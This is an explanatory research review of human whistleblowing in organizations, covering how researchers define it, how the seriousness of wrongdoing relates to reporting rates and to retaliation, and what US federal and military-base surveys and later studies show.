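# How the seriousness of wrongdoing affects whistleblowing and retaliation

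## What do researchers mean by whistleblowing, seriousness and retaliation?

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organization by someone who works there or once did. Large-scale survey research on it began in the United States in 1980, soon after Congress passed a law protecting civil servants who spoke up. Around the same time, two management scholars, Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, began to build a theory of who reports wrongdoing and what happens to them. They claimed, among other things, that people report serious wrongdoing more often than minor wrongdoing, and that organizations punish whistleblowers more when those organizations depend on the wrongdoing. If both claims hold, the most serious cases may attract the most reports and also the worst retaliation. That prospect now concerns employees of AI companies who fear a catastrophe. Testing the claims requires care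 because researchers have used "serious", "reported" and "retaliated" to mean several different things.

### The definition

Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) defines whistleblowing as current or former members of an organization disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organizations that "may be able to effect action". Much of the field starts from this definition.

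The membership requirement excludes journalists, who may publish disclosures that other people make. It includes auditors whose job obliges them to report, and people who stay anonymous. Near and Miceli add that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so a chief executive who cancels a fraudulent scheme is not a whistleblower. In *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, a review of research methods, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) cite the broader view that privileged access to an organization's information is enough, which would include consultants and contractors.

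"Illegitimate" is the least precise word in the definition. Near and Miceli take the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a practice is legitimate when members and society accept it as within the organization's authority. A lawful practice can therefore be illegitimate. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, and the rule lost its legitimacy when employees stopped accepting it. The observer judges whether a practice is illegitimate, and may be mistaken. Someone who only dislikes a policy and suggests a better one is not blowing the whistle.

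Telling someone about wrongdoing counts as whistleblowing only if that person can do something about it, so complaining to a spouse does not count. Researchers disagree about whether telling a manager counts. King (1999) notes that Farrell and Petersen recognize only disclosures to outsiders. Near and Miceli include internal reports because any report shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and intends to stop it. They concede that internal and external reports may unfold differently, but researchers could only find that out by studying both.

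The survey evidence favours the broad definition. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which guards the US civil service against improper personnel decisions, published the first federal survey in *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981). Over 78 percent of those who reported wrongdoing told their immediate supervisor. Thirty years later, only 0.6 percent of federal employees who had seen wrongdoing took it to the news media. A researcher who counted only external disclosures would have very few people to study and would miss the internal complaint that often comes first.

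### Four decisions

Near and Miceli break the whistleblowing process into four decisions, two by the observer and two by the organization. Suppose an engineer at a hospital ventilator manufacturer discovers that a batch shipped without its final pressure test, although the paperwork records a pass.

She first has to decide whether what she has seen is wrong. She is more likely to think so if the evidence is clear, or if the conduct conflicts with her own values or the firm's stated standards. A signed test sheet from a day when the test rig was out of service would be hard to explain innocently, whereas a missing sheet might be a filing error. If she decides that nothing is wrong, the process ends, and researchers won't count her as an observer of wrongdoing in their surveys.

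Next she decides whether to report it. Seriousness affects this decision, as do her knowledge of where to complain, the lack of any other remedy, her family's support, the chance of another job, and what she expects to lose by reporting. Efficacy, her belief that a report would stop the shipments, may be a threshold. Near and Miceli suggest that if a report looks futile to her, the risk of retaliation becomes irrelevant, because she would stay silent anyway.

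If she does report, managers must decide whether to stop the practice. They are more likely to resume testing if they have an alternative, such as a second rig, and if they expect doing nothing to hurt them badly. They may also sincerely believe that the test was redundant.

The last decision is whether to punish the engineer. Managers are more likely to do so when they can easily replace her, think her charge is frivolous, or see no alternative to the practice she questioned. The third condition is the basis for the theory that organizations retaliate more when they depend on the wrongdoing. In the model, both of the organization's decisions follow from the report, but neither determines the other, so the firm can recall the ventilators and still sideline the engineer, or keep shipping them and leave her alone.

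The cycle can also restart if the engineer's managers ignore her, because she may then go to a regulator or report the reprisal itself as a new wrong. Near and Miceli say that every case goes through the steps in this order. That seems too rigid, because a manager could suspend her while investigators are still deciding whether she is right.

### The federal and military surveys

In December 1980 the Board mailed a questionnaire to the homes of 13,076 randomly chosen employees in 15 departments and agencies. It sampled the whole workforce instead of seeking out known whistleblowers so that it could count the observers who kept quiet and the reports that ended without incident, both of which are missing from collections of famous cases. An academic study, *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985),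 later analysed nearly 8,600 questionnaires from 15 organizations, figures that match the 1980 survey.

The Merit Systems Protection Board repeated the exercise in 1983, 1992 and 2010. Its *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports the 1983 results, and its *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares those from 1992 and 2010.

| Federal survey | Replies | Response rate | Saw wrongdoing in the past year | Reporters who said others knew they were the source |
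|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 (15 agencies) | 8,592 | 66% | 45% | 76% |
| 1983 (executive branch) | 4,897 | 65% | 23% | 61% |
| 1992 | 13,432 | 64% | 18% | 53% |
| 2010 | about 42,000 | 58% | 11% | 43% |

Some of the fall in observed wrongdoing after 1980 may come from a change in the questionnaire. In 1980 respondents went through a list of ten kinds of wrongdoing and answered for each. In 1983 they were first asked a single yes-or-no question, and only those who said yes saw the list. A checklist helps people remember, though the Board doubted that wording alone could explain such a large drop. The follow-up questions covered one activity per person, which was the most serious one in 1983 and either the most serious or the one with the greatest personal impact in 1980. The reporting rates therefore describe how people handled a standout case and give little information about how they handled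 the minor wrongdoing they also noticed.

The other main source is a survey of a US military base in the Midwest by Michael Rehg, Miceli, Near and James Van Scotter. According to INFORMS, the scholarly society that published their 2008 article on retaliation, the base had 9,900 employees, two-thirds of them civilians. Of the 3,288 who replied, 37 percent (roughly 1,200 people) had seen wrongdoing in the past year. The categories included sexual harassment and illegal discrimination, which the early federal lists did not name, so the 37 percent is not directly comparable with the federal figures. The survey covers a single site, but the researchers modelled how severe the retaliation was as well as whether it occurred.

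### Measuring seriousness

Researchers use "seriousness" to mean at least five things: the size of the harm, the money involved, how often the wrongdoing happens, how many people it hurts, and what type it is. The same act can be serious in one sense and minor in another. Skipping the ventilator test might save the firm a few thousand dollars and happen only once, yet endanger dozens of patients.

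The federal surveys measured seriousness mainly by money and frequency. In 1980 the Board asked for the dollar value of theft, bribery and waste, from under $100 to over $100,000. For abuse of office, favours to contractors, dangers to public health and other serious violations, it asked only whether they occurred rarely, occasionally or frequently. In 1983 it asked each observer for both dollar value and frequency. Neither questionnaire asked how many people the activity had hurt or might hurt. A hazard capable of killing thousands in a single accident could be recorded as "once or rarely", with no dollar value. Any attempt to extend the federal results to catastrophic risks has to take this omission into account.

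The type of wrongdoing is easier to record than its seriousness. *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, a 2004 article based on the military-base data, separates mismanagement, sexual harassment and unspecified legal violations from stealing, waste, safety problems and discrimination. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, a study of management accountants' views of financial fraud, found that type and perceived seriousness are related. But type is at best a rough proxy for seriousness, because a "safety problem" can be a loose handrail or a cracked pressure vessel.

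In the military-base research on retaliation, seriousness includes the wrongdoer's power, according to INFORMS. Powerful wrongdoers can retaliate more easily even when the harm is small, so a link between seriousness in this sense and retaliation could reflect the wrongdoer's power as much as the harm.

### Counting reports and retaliation

The reporting rate is the number of people who reported divided by the number who observed wrongdoing. Retaliation rates usually have a narrower base, the reporters whose identity became known. Take an invented agency with 1,000 employees, where 200 see wrongdoing, 80 report it, 40 of those become known as the source, and 12 of the 40 suffer retaliation. The reporting rate is 80 out of 200, or 40 percent. The retaliation rate depends on the denominator:

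| Retaliation against 12 people, as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| 40 identified reporters | 30% |
| 80 reporters | 15% |
| 200 observers | 6% |
| 1,000 employees | 1.2% |

All four figures are correct. An observer who is thinking of reporting openly needs the first, while a headline writer may prefer the last.

The real figures vary just as widely. In 2010, 36 percent of federal employees who had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing told the Merit Systems Protection Board that they had experienced reprisal or a threat of it. These were about 400 people, or 1 percent of the more than 40,000 respondents. Whistleblower Network News' *Growing number of federal employees report increase in discrimination and whistleblower reprisals* (2019) gives a third federal figure for 2010, 8.1 percent, which appears to be the share of all employees who perceived reprisal against themselves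 or a colleague for whistleblowing.

Changing the denominator can reverse a trend. In the 14 agencies that the Board surveyed in both 1980 and 1983, reprisal or threats rose from 20 to 23 percent of identified reporters, while the share of reporters who stayed anonymous rose from 24 to 41 percent. If no anonymous reporter faced reprisal or threats, the rate among all reporters fell from about 15 percent to about 14. The Board made that assumption itself, and in the 1980 data its staff discarded claims of reprisal from people who had said nobody identified them.

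Surveys also differ in what they count as reporting. The 1983 questionnaire told respondents that discussing the matter with family, or mentioning it informally to co-workers, was not a report, and 30 percent of observers said they had reported. The 2010 questionnaire included family, friends and co-workers in its list of possible recipients, and 65 percent ticked at least one option. Only 33 percent had told their immediate supervisor. Because the definitions differ, the rise from 30 to 65 percent does not mean that reporting more than doubled.

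Besides frequency, retaliation can be measured by its severity and comprehensiveness. Severity is how harsh the treatment was. A firm that snubs half its whistleblowers retaliates more frequently than one that fires a tenth of them, but less severely. Comprehensiveness is how many forms of retaliation one person suffered.

Measuring only the frequency of retaliation would miss a change in the federal data between 1992 and 2010. The share of identified reporters who experienced reprisal or threats was almost the same, at 36.9 percent in 1992 and 36.2 percent in 2010. But the Board also asked victims which forms the reprisal took, from shunning and poor appraisals to demotion and dismissal, and let them choose as many as applied. Adding up the percentages for treatment they actually experienced gives an average of about 3.0 forms per victim in 1992 and 4.6 in 2010. The numbers of victims are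 small, and a survey of current employees misses most of those who lost their jobs.

### What people did and what they say they would do

All the rates so far come from people describing real events. Many other researchers run intention studies, in which participants read about a case and say how they would respond. In one study in Fischer and Gollwitzer's review, participants said whether they would report a higher-ranking officer who let soldiers hitchhike at forbidden times and places. Such studies are cheap and let a researcher change one feature of the case, such as its seriousness, while holding the rest constant. But participants can easily guess the right answer, and they risk nothing by giving it.

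A few experiments stage the wrongdoing instead. In one, the experimenter told students that a sensory-deprivation study had caused panic and hallucinations, then asked them to recommend it to fellow students as exciting. They could alert an ethics committee through a postbox in the laboratory. When Fischer and Gollwitzer compared two studies of each kind, more than 60 percent of participants in the written scenarios chose to report, against fewer than 40 percent in the staged situations and in laboratory games where reporting cost money. The cases also differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much people overstate their willingness to report. Fischer and Gollwitzer treat intention and behaviour as separate, and cite a 2005 meta-analysis which found that the two do not necessarily share predictors.

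A single document can cover both actual and hypothetical reporting. In 2010 the Board asked observers of wrongdoing what they had done, and asked every respondent, including the large majority who had seen no wrongdoing, what would encourage them to report it.

Near and Miceli point out that surveys of real events rely on respondents' memories, and that respondents are the only source of information about both what they did and what led them to do it. People who took the risk of reporting may later remember the wrongdoing as more serious than it seemed at the time, and those who kept quiet may remember it as less serious.

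## Do people report serious wrongdoing more often?

People report serious wrongdoing more often, but the difference is modest. In surveys of real cases, observers of serious or repeated wrongdoing are somewhat more likely to have reported it, yet about half of all observers tell nobody who could act on it. Studies of imagined cases show a stronger and more consistent effect. This discrepancy matters because researchers have studied imagined cases far more often than real ones.

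### Evidence from real cases

In a 1985 study that appears to draw on the 1980 federal survey, Miceli and Near compared observers of wrongdoing who reported it with those who kept quiet. Those who reported were more likely to have convincing evidence, to have seen serious wrongdoing and to have felt its effects themselves. The study used discriminant analysis, which finds the mix of characteristics that best separates two groups, so it does not directly show how many more people would report if the wrongdoing were more serious.

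Australian evidence is similar. Cassematis and Wortley (2013), in *Prediction of Whistleblowing or Non-reporting Observation*, tried to distinguish reporters from silent observers in the Australian public sector. The two most influential variables were how serious people thought the wrongdoing was and whether they felt it had victimized them personally. These are hard to separate, since a person whom the wrongdoing has hurt will probably also judge it more serious. Observers of a danger to the general public may lack this personal motive, because they are often no more exposed to it than anyone else. Fischer et al. (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, state that reporting rises with severity and cite these same two studies, published nearly three decades apart.

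Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, used the 2010 federal survey to measure how seriousness affects reporting. Of the 3,770 respondents who had seen wrongdoing, they counted as whistleblowers only the 1,764 who had told someone in a position to act, such as a supervisor, an inspector general, a journalist or a member of Congress. Another 1,312 had told nobody. The researchers excluded 601 who had told only family, friends, co-workers or an unspecified "other", and 93 who did not answer.

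The researchers then tested 14 attitudes to see which distinguished whistleblowers from people who stayed silent. The strongest was concern for people outside the organization. Each extra point of this concern on a five-point scale raised the odds of reporting by about a third, so some people do respond to harm to strangers. (The odds are the number of people who report for each person who does not, so a reporting rate of 50 percent means odds of one.)

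In the *Supplementary Material* to that article (2019), Dungan and colleagues added two features of the wrongdoing itself: how often it happened and how much it cost. Frequency made a clear difference. Each step up the three-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.30. Applied to the mix of cases in the survey, that figure gives roughly these rates among the 3,076 people who had either reported or told nobody:

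| How often the wrongdoing happened | Share of cases | Estimated reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Once or rarely | 18% | 49% |
| Occasionally | 35% | 56% |
| Frequently | 47% | 62% |

Out of every 100 people who see wrongdoing, about 13 more report it when it is frequent than when it happens once, though the margin of error allows for anything from about 9 to 17.

Some of that difference may have little to do with how serious the wrongdoing is. An employee who sees a false invoice every month has twelve chances a year to report it, and gathers more evidence each time. Repeated wrongdoing may also weaken employees' loyalty. Employees who worried about getting colleagues into trouble or damaging the agency's reputation were less likely to report, but this link weakened and lost statistical significance once Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing occurred.

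The dollar cost of the wrongdoing made no detectable difference to whether observers reported it. Each step up the dollar scale reduced the odds of reporting by about 4%, which could easily be chance. Over a third of observers had seen wrongdoing that cost more than $100,000, so a shortage of expensive cases does not explain the result. The 1980 survey also measured both cost and frequency. If each was related to reporting then as it was in 2010, frequency may account for much of the effect that Miceli and Near attributed to seriousness.

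### Safety problems

Dollar amounts and frequency don't measure danger to life. The survey of the Midwestern military base in *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* comes closer because it treated safety problems as a separate type. Employees were significantly less likely to report safety problems than mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations. Stealing, waste and discrimination were also in the less-reported group. Type also affected reporting among the accountants in *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*.

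The safety category may have contained many small hazards. If so, we can infer little from the low rate about how often people report grave ones. The quality of people's evidence also varied with the type of wrongdoing, which is another possible explanation for the low rate.

But the main reason silent observers gave, across the base, was that they thought nothing could be done to put the situation right. This fits Near and Miceli's idea of efficacy as a threshold. A manager can discipline a harasser in a week, but removing a hazard may take new equipment or a halt to operations, and a junior employee may doubt that anyone will approve either. If the most serious problems also look the hardest to fix, their seriousness will encourage people to report them while the apparent futility of reporting discourages them.

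*When do people whistle-blow?* (Fradera, 2012) describes a later analysis of the same base, in which Miceli and her colleagues found that people reported more when they had better evidence, a proactive personality, or leverage over the issue. A finance specialist, for example, has leverage over a suspicious budget but not over a case of age discrimination. People reported less when their co-workers were afraid to report or when they assumed that someone else would do it. That assumption could be especially common with large hazards, which many people in an organization may know about. Fradera does not list seriousness among the predictors, but this does not show that it had no effect.

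### Imagined cases

Studies of people's intention to report give a clearer answer. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of what makes people willing to report. All fourteen that tested the severity of the wrongdoing found that people were more willing to report more serious cases. Some scenario studies outside that group have found no effect, so the evidence is a little less consistent than this result suggests. The count also doesn't show how large the effect is. Of the 217 studies, 117 used invented scenarios, 70 asked about people's general views, and only 30 concerned past events.

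In the meta-analysis *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, to estimate how strongly different factors are related to whistleblowing. Characteristics of the wrongdoing, the person and the workplace were all more strongly related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they had reported it.

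A correlation is a number between −1 and 1, with zero meaning no relationship, and small correlations are easier to judge as reporting rates. Suppose that half of all observers see minor wrongdoing, half see serious wrongdoing, and 50 percent report overall:

| Correlation between seriousness and reporting | Report minor wrongdoing | Report serious wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.20 | 40% | 60% |
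| 0.30 | 35% | 65% |

The estimates for frequency in the 2010 federal survey correspond to a correlation of about 0.10. Even in the bottom row, about a third of the people who saw serious wrongdoing would not report it.

A newer meta-analysis shows how pooled figures can mislead, though it does not update the 2005 results on seriousness. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had been surprised to find that people were more willing to report wrongdoers they were close to. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) analysed 22 experiments and found two opposite effects. People were less willing to report a friend or trusted colleague, but more willing to report someone near their own rank than someone far above it. A pooled figure for seriousness could mislead in the same way, because "seriousness" covers at least as many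 different things as "closeness" does, and the federal results for frequency and cost already differ in direction.

### Why intentions overstate the effect

People exaggerate their willingness to report wrongdoing, but this inflates the measured effect of seriousness only if they exaggerate more in more serious cases. If everyone overstated their willingness by 20 percentage points in every case, the difference between minor and serious cases would stay the same.

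Seriousness probably affects what people say they would report more than what they actually report. Few people would admit that they would ignore a lethal defect, while many would readily admit to ignoring a padded expense claim. Scenarios also state how serious the case is, whereas a real observer usually has to infer it from incomplete information and may well be wrong. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why come forward with information on a fraud?* describes a study of intentions in which people who saw the wrongdoing as very serious were willing to report it almost regardless of whether they would receive a financial reward. The federal employees who had seen losses of over $100,000 did not show the same willingness.

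Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, surveyed 1,416 employees of companies in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked everyone else to imagine a similar case and say whether they would report it. Their stated willingness was higher than the first group's actual reporting. His averages and correlations imply that about 42 percent of the people with a real case had reported it.

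Oelrich argues that the same factors drive real and imagined decisions but that people misjudge their strength. In his main analysis, fear of retaliation had a coefficient of −0.32 in real cases and −0.08 in imagined ones, which suggests people greatly underestimate how much fear will affect them. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because people with real cases could only answer yes or no, which he scored as five and one, whereas the others could also choose the points in between. When he kept only the most definite answers to the imagined case, the coefficients were −0.40 and −0.35, and the difference was no longer significant. Dungan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the federal data, where fear of reprisal predicted intentions but not actual reports.

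Oelrich asked everyone about a "significant" crime, so his survey cannot show whether imagined cases exaggerate the effect of seriousness in particular. The best evidence for that is still the 2005 meta-analysis, but Oelrich points out that it combined studies with different designs, so some of the difference between intention and action may come from how researchers collected the data.

Surveys of real events may also understate the effect. The 2010 questionnaire asked each person about the most serious problem they had seen, which removed many trivial cases and left less variation in seriousness. Measuring frequency in three broad categories weakens correlations too. Serious wrongdoing may involve senior people more often, and Batolas and colleagues' results suggest that observers hesitate to report them. Experiments can remove the influence of seniority, but real observers respond to the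 whole situation, so the survey figure is the better guide to how many reports an organization will receive.

### Do reporters exaggerate in hindsight?

Surveys also depend on memory. People who reported wrongdoing may remember it as more serious than it seemed at the time, and those who stayed silent may remember it as less serious. Either error could make seriousness and reporting appear linked even if seriousness didn't affect the decision to report.

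In the federal data, people who reported wrongdoing remembered it as more frequent than silent observers did, but not as more expensive. That counts against general exaggeration, which should have inflated both, although frequency is a matter of judgement and easier to exaggerate than a sum of money that may appear in the accounts. Reporters may also have learned during an investigation that the wrongdoing happened more often than they had realized. Their memory would then be accurate, but they would have learned this too late for it to affect their decision to report.

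The 2010 survey also asked people how much doubts about whether a case was serious enough, or whether they had enough proof, would affect their decision to report wrongdoing in future. Among employees who had observed wrongdoing, each extra point on a four-point scale was associated with 17 percent lower odds of having reported it. But stronger doubts did not make these observers less willing to report a hypothetical case, which we would expect if such doubts held people back. Among employees who had seen no wrongdoing, those with stronger doubts were, if anything, slightly more willing to report. The doubts therefore look more like an excuse, perhaps one that some silent observers adopted later to explain their silence. It is also possible that doubts deter people only when a real colleague is accused.

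Dungan and colleagues also worried about after-the-fact justification, mainly because it could have distorted their findings on moral values. They therefore ran a second study, in which 150 American workers answered questions about their values and workplaces before learning that the survey concerned whistleblowing. Loyalty and concern for others still predicted willingness to report, but concern that a case "might not be serious enough" did not. The study supports their conclusions about values but adds no evidence that seriousness affects reporting, and it again measured intentions rather than actual reporting.

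Scenario experiments largely avoid the problem, because the researcher sets how serious the case is before participants choose what to do. Hindsight cannot explain why participants are more willing to report the more serious version. Together with the surveys, this makes it likely that seriousness encourages reporting. It is harder to say how much of the 13-point difference in the federal data would remain if seriousness were judged only by what each observer knew at the time. Researchers could find out by having independent judges rate the cases from documents, without knowing who had reported.

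### The observers who stay silent

Estimates of silence vary widely, partly because the settings and the definitions of reporting differ:

| Who | Share who did not report |
|---|---|
| US federal employees who saw wrongdoing, 2010 (Dungan and colleagues) | 52% |
| Employees in China, Germany and Russia who suspected a significant economic crime (Oelrich) | about 58% |
| Employees who saw misconduct, Global Business Ethics Survey, 2018 (cited by Batolas and colleagues) | nearly 30% |
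| Participants in a laboratory study, 2012 (cited by Dungan and colleagues) | 91% |

The federal figure of 52 percent combines the 36 percent who told nobody with the 16 percent who told only family, friends, co-workers or an unspecified "other". Some of those who told an "other" may have reached a person who could act, so 52 percent is probably slightly too high. The figure covers the most serious problem each person had seen. Among people who either reported or told nobody, an estimated 38 percent stayed silent even when the wrongdoing was frequent. Cost had no detectable effect, so silence was probably about as common when the loss ran to six figures.

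Waste made up 60 percent of the wrongdoing that federal observers described, while dangers to public health or safety made up 4 percent (about 150 observers). The survey therefore gives a fair idea of how often officials report a badly managed programme, but a poor one of how often they would report something that could kill many people.

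## Does retaliation grow with the seriousness of what is reported?

Retaliation probably does grow with the seriousness of what is reported, but the evidence is thin and doesn't show how large the effect is. Two studies that Near and Miceli published in the 1980s linked serious wrongdoing to more retaliation, and a 2008 study of a Midwestern military base found the same link for women but not for men. The link may exist partly because people report serious cases to outsiders more often, or because serious cases more often involve powerful wrongdoers. In either case, a whistleblower reporting serious wrongdoing would still face the extra risk.

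### How common retaliation is

Famous whistleblowing stories tend to end badly for the whistleblower. Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, asked whether most whistleblowers really suffer retaliation or whether this is a myth. In the federal surveys, most do not. In 1980, 55 percent of identified reporters told the Merit Systems Protection Board that nothing had happened to them as a result, and about 11 percent said that management had given them credit. The two later surveys give more detail, and respondents could choose several answers:

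| What identified reporters said happened | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 44% |
| Management gave them credit | 9% | 7% |
| Co-workers were unhappy with them | 18% | 18% |
| Their supervisor was unhappy with them | 31% | 29% |
| Someone above their supervisor was unhappy | 36% | 28% |
| Someone threatened them with reprisal | 12% | 13% |
| They received an actual reprisal | 19% | 22% |

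Displeasure was more common than punishment. The reported rate of punishment also seems to have depended on the question. The Merit Systems Protection Board got the overall rates of 37 percent in 1992 and 36 percent in 2010 by separately asking whether management had retaliated or threatened to within the past year. In the table, threats and actual reprisals add up to only 31 percent for 1992, and the combined rate would be lower if anyone reported both. That gap of at least six points is as large as some of the effects that researchers look for.

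The rate was similar at the military base, where 37 percent of identified whistleblowers experienced some retaliation. This figure comes from *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, as cited in the systematic review *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025). The most common forms, according to INFORMS, were poor appraisals, closer scrutiny by management and verbal harassment. Co-workers also avoided some whistleblowers or withheld information they needed for their jobs.

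Retaliation looks far worse in samples that researchers recruit through support groups. In 2018, Kenny and Fotaki surveyed 92 whistleblowers for *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, finding them through advocacy groups and personal contacts. Edirisinghe and colleagues report that employers had dismissed 63 percent of them and had demoted 62 percent or given them more menial work. But Kenny and Fotaki recruited only whistleblowers who had left their role because of the disclosure, since they wanted to measure the cost of losing a position, which averaged £216,987 per person. Such a sample cannot show how often whistleblowers lose their position, because it omits everyone who reported something and stayed in the same job.

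Surveys of current employees have the opposite weakness, because they usually miss people who have been fired. In a 2010 survey, about 9 percent of the federal employees who described reprisals or threats said they had been fired. The Merit Systems Protection Board found this odd, because the survey could only have reached them if the government had reinstated or rehired them.

These missing people could hide an effect of seriousness. Suppose 100 employees report minor wrongdoing and 100 report serious wrongdoing. Managers retaliate against 20 of those who reported minor wrongdoing, dismissing 2 of them, and against 40 of those who reported serious wrongdoing, dismissing 20. A later survey of the workforce would reach 98 people from the first group, including 18 victims, and 80 from the second, including 20 victims. The measured retaliation rates would be 18 and 25 percent, a gap of about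 7 points instead of the true 20.

### Evidence from the federal surveys

Few researchers have studied what happens after a report. Edirisinghe and colleagues found 34 empirical studies, the earliest from 1982, and 26 of them included participants from the United States. They considered only journals on an Australian list of business publications. This excluded 656 of the 1,077 papers their search found, so the review may have missed relevant work in medical or engineering journals.

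The review cites three studies for a link between seriousness and retaliation: Near and Miceli's *Retaliation against whistle-blowers* (1986), a 1989 study by the same pair, and the 2008 study of the military base. It describes a positive correlation between seriousness and the comprehensiveness of retaliation (the number of forms it took), but does not give the correlation's strength.

For the 1989 study, Miceli and Near reanalysed the federal surveys of 1980 and 1983. They used hierarchical regression, adding groups of possible causes one at a time to check whether each group improved the prediction. Retaliation was associated with serious wrongdoing and with hostility from co-workers, supervisors and top managers. The hostility result is not very informative, because a supervisor's hostility is often part of the retaliation. The whistleblower's pay and length of service generally made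 no significant difference.

The Board drew a new random sample for each survey, so the data describe the workforce at two points in time but cannot show how managers treated the same person before and after a report. Edirisinghe and colleagues nevertheless class this study as longitudinal, with a gap of three years.

The number of identified reporters also limits what we can learn from these surveys. In the 14 agencies that took part both times, up to 814 identified reporters answered the Merit Systems Protection Board's question about consequences in 1980, and 244 did in 1983. If half had reported minor wrongdoing and half serious wrongdoing, chance alone could easily produce a gap between their retaliation rates of 5 or 6 points in 1980 and about 11 points in 1983. A modest effect of seriousness would therefore be hard to detect in the 1983 data. If the 1986 study also drew on the 1980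 survey, as seems likely, the two federal results overlap and are not independent evidence.

The questionnaires did not measure danger to life, so any link between seriousness and retaliation in these data applies only to expensive or repeated wrongdoing. An organization may also have come to depend on wrongdoing that happens often, which would be a separate reason for it to retaliate.

Seriousness can also correlate with the comprehensiveness of retaliation without affecting the chance of suffering any. If 30 percent of whistleblowers suffered retaliation in both minor and serious cases, but victims suffered two forms of it in minor cases and four in serious ones, the average would double from 0.6 forms per whistleblower to 1.2. A potential whistleblower with a serious case would then face worse retaliation if it came, but no greater chance of it.

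The 2010 federal survey could supply a better estimate. It recorded the cost and frequency of the wrongdoing, and any reprisal, for the same people. About 1,100 of them were identified reporters, which is enough to detect a gap in reprisal rates of roughly six percentage points or more between two groups of equal size.

### Men and women at the military base

Rehg, Miceli and colleagues (2008), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, tested several possible causes together. They used structural equation modelling, a method that combines related survey answers into underlying factors, such as seriousness, and estimates how strongly the factors are connected. Women perceived more retaliation than men, and different factors predicted it:

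| Significantly related to retaliation? | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of support from others | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower's low power | Yes | No |
| Serious wrongdoing | No | Yes |
| Wrongdoing that directly affected the whistleblower | No | Yes |

The results for men fit the idea that an organization hesitates to punish people it needs, but Miceli told INFORMS that even women with significant power in the organization were not protected. Edirisinghe and colleagues summarize the associations in this study as stronger for men, but the study's abstract reports a link between seriousness and retaliation only for women.

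The cases of sexual harassment and discrimination in the survey may help explain the difference, because such wrongdoing often hurts the person who reports it. A woman who reports harassment by her own commander, for example, is reporting serious wrongdoing, was directly harmed by it, and faces a powerful opponent. The seriousness factor in the model included the wrongdoer's power, so it cannot separate how serious the harassment was from the commander's ability to punish her.

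Seriousness may still affect retaliation against men. The result for men was not statistically significant, but the effect may be small or there may have been too few cases to detect it. Only some of the observers at the base had reported the wrongdoing and become known as the source. The authors also called for research at other organizations.

### The management accountants

*Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (Somers and Casal, 2011), a study of management accountants, found no relationship between the type of fraud and retaliation. This contradicted earlier research, including the 2004 study of the military base, where retaliation varied with the type of wrongdoing.

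But wrongdoing of the same type can vary widely in seriousness. Embezzlement, for example, covers both a clerk who takes $200 and a finance director who takes $20 million. If employers punished people only for exposing large thefts, retaliation would depend heavily on seriousness, but two types of theft with the same share of large cases would still have the same retaliation rate.

Type of wrongdoing was related to perceived seriousness among the accountants, so it may be related to retaliation at least indirectly, though the link could be very weak. Suppose that type correlates at 0.3 with seriousness, and seriousness correlates at 0.2 with retaliation. If type has no other influence on retaliation, the correlation between them is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. A researcher would need about 2,200 whistleblowers to have a good chance of detecting it.

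Somers and Casal also measured retaliation coarsely. According to Edirisinghe and colleagues, they used a single yes-or-no question, whereas some of the other studies asked about as many as 24 forms of retaliation. An accountant who received one cold appraisal and another who lost her job would both have answered yes. If serious cases bring harsher treatment without bringing retaliation more often, a yes-or-no question will miss the difference. The accountants' results therefore show that the type of fraud is a poor guide to the risk of retaliation in their profession, but they provide little evidence about the effect of seriousness.

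### Does going outside explain the link?

People may be more likely to report serious wrongdoing than minor wrongdoing to a regulator or journalist, and organizations may punish external reporting more than internal reporting. If both are true, retaliation would be more common in serious cases even if managers ignored the seriousness of the wrongdoing.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that 20 percent of internal reports and 60 percent of external reports lead to retaliation, regardless of seriousness. Whistleblowers take 10 percent of minor cases outside the organization and 40 percent of serious ones. For every 100 reports of each kind:

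| | Minor cases | Serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reports | 90 | 60 |
| Retaliation after an internal report (20%) | 18 | 12 |
| External reports | 10 | 40 |
| Retaliation after an external report (60%) | 6 | 24 |
| Total who suffer retaliation | 24 | 36 |

Retaliation follows 24 percent of minor cases and 36 percent of serious ones, but seriousness has no direct effect on whether managers retaliate. Seriousness affects which channel people use to report, and the channel affects retaliation. In statistical terms, the channel is a mediator that accounts for the whole effect.

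In the example, people with serious cases suffer retaliation one and a half times as often as people with less serious ones, so it would be wrong to tell whistleblowers that a serious case carries no extra risk. A researcher who compared internal reports only with other internal reports, and external reports only with other external ones, would find that seriousness made no difference. The added risk therefore comes from the choice between internal and external reporting. A person who was certain to stay inside the organization would face a 20 percent risk in either kind of case, but knowing this is useful only if an internal report has some prospect of stopping the wrongdoing.

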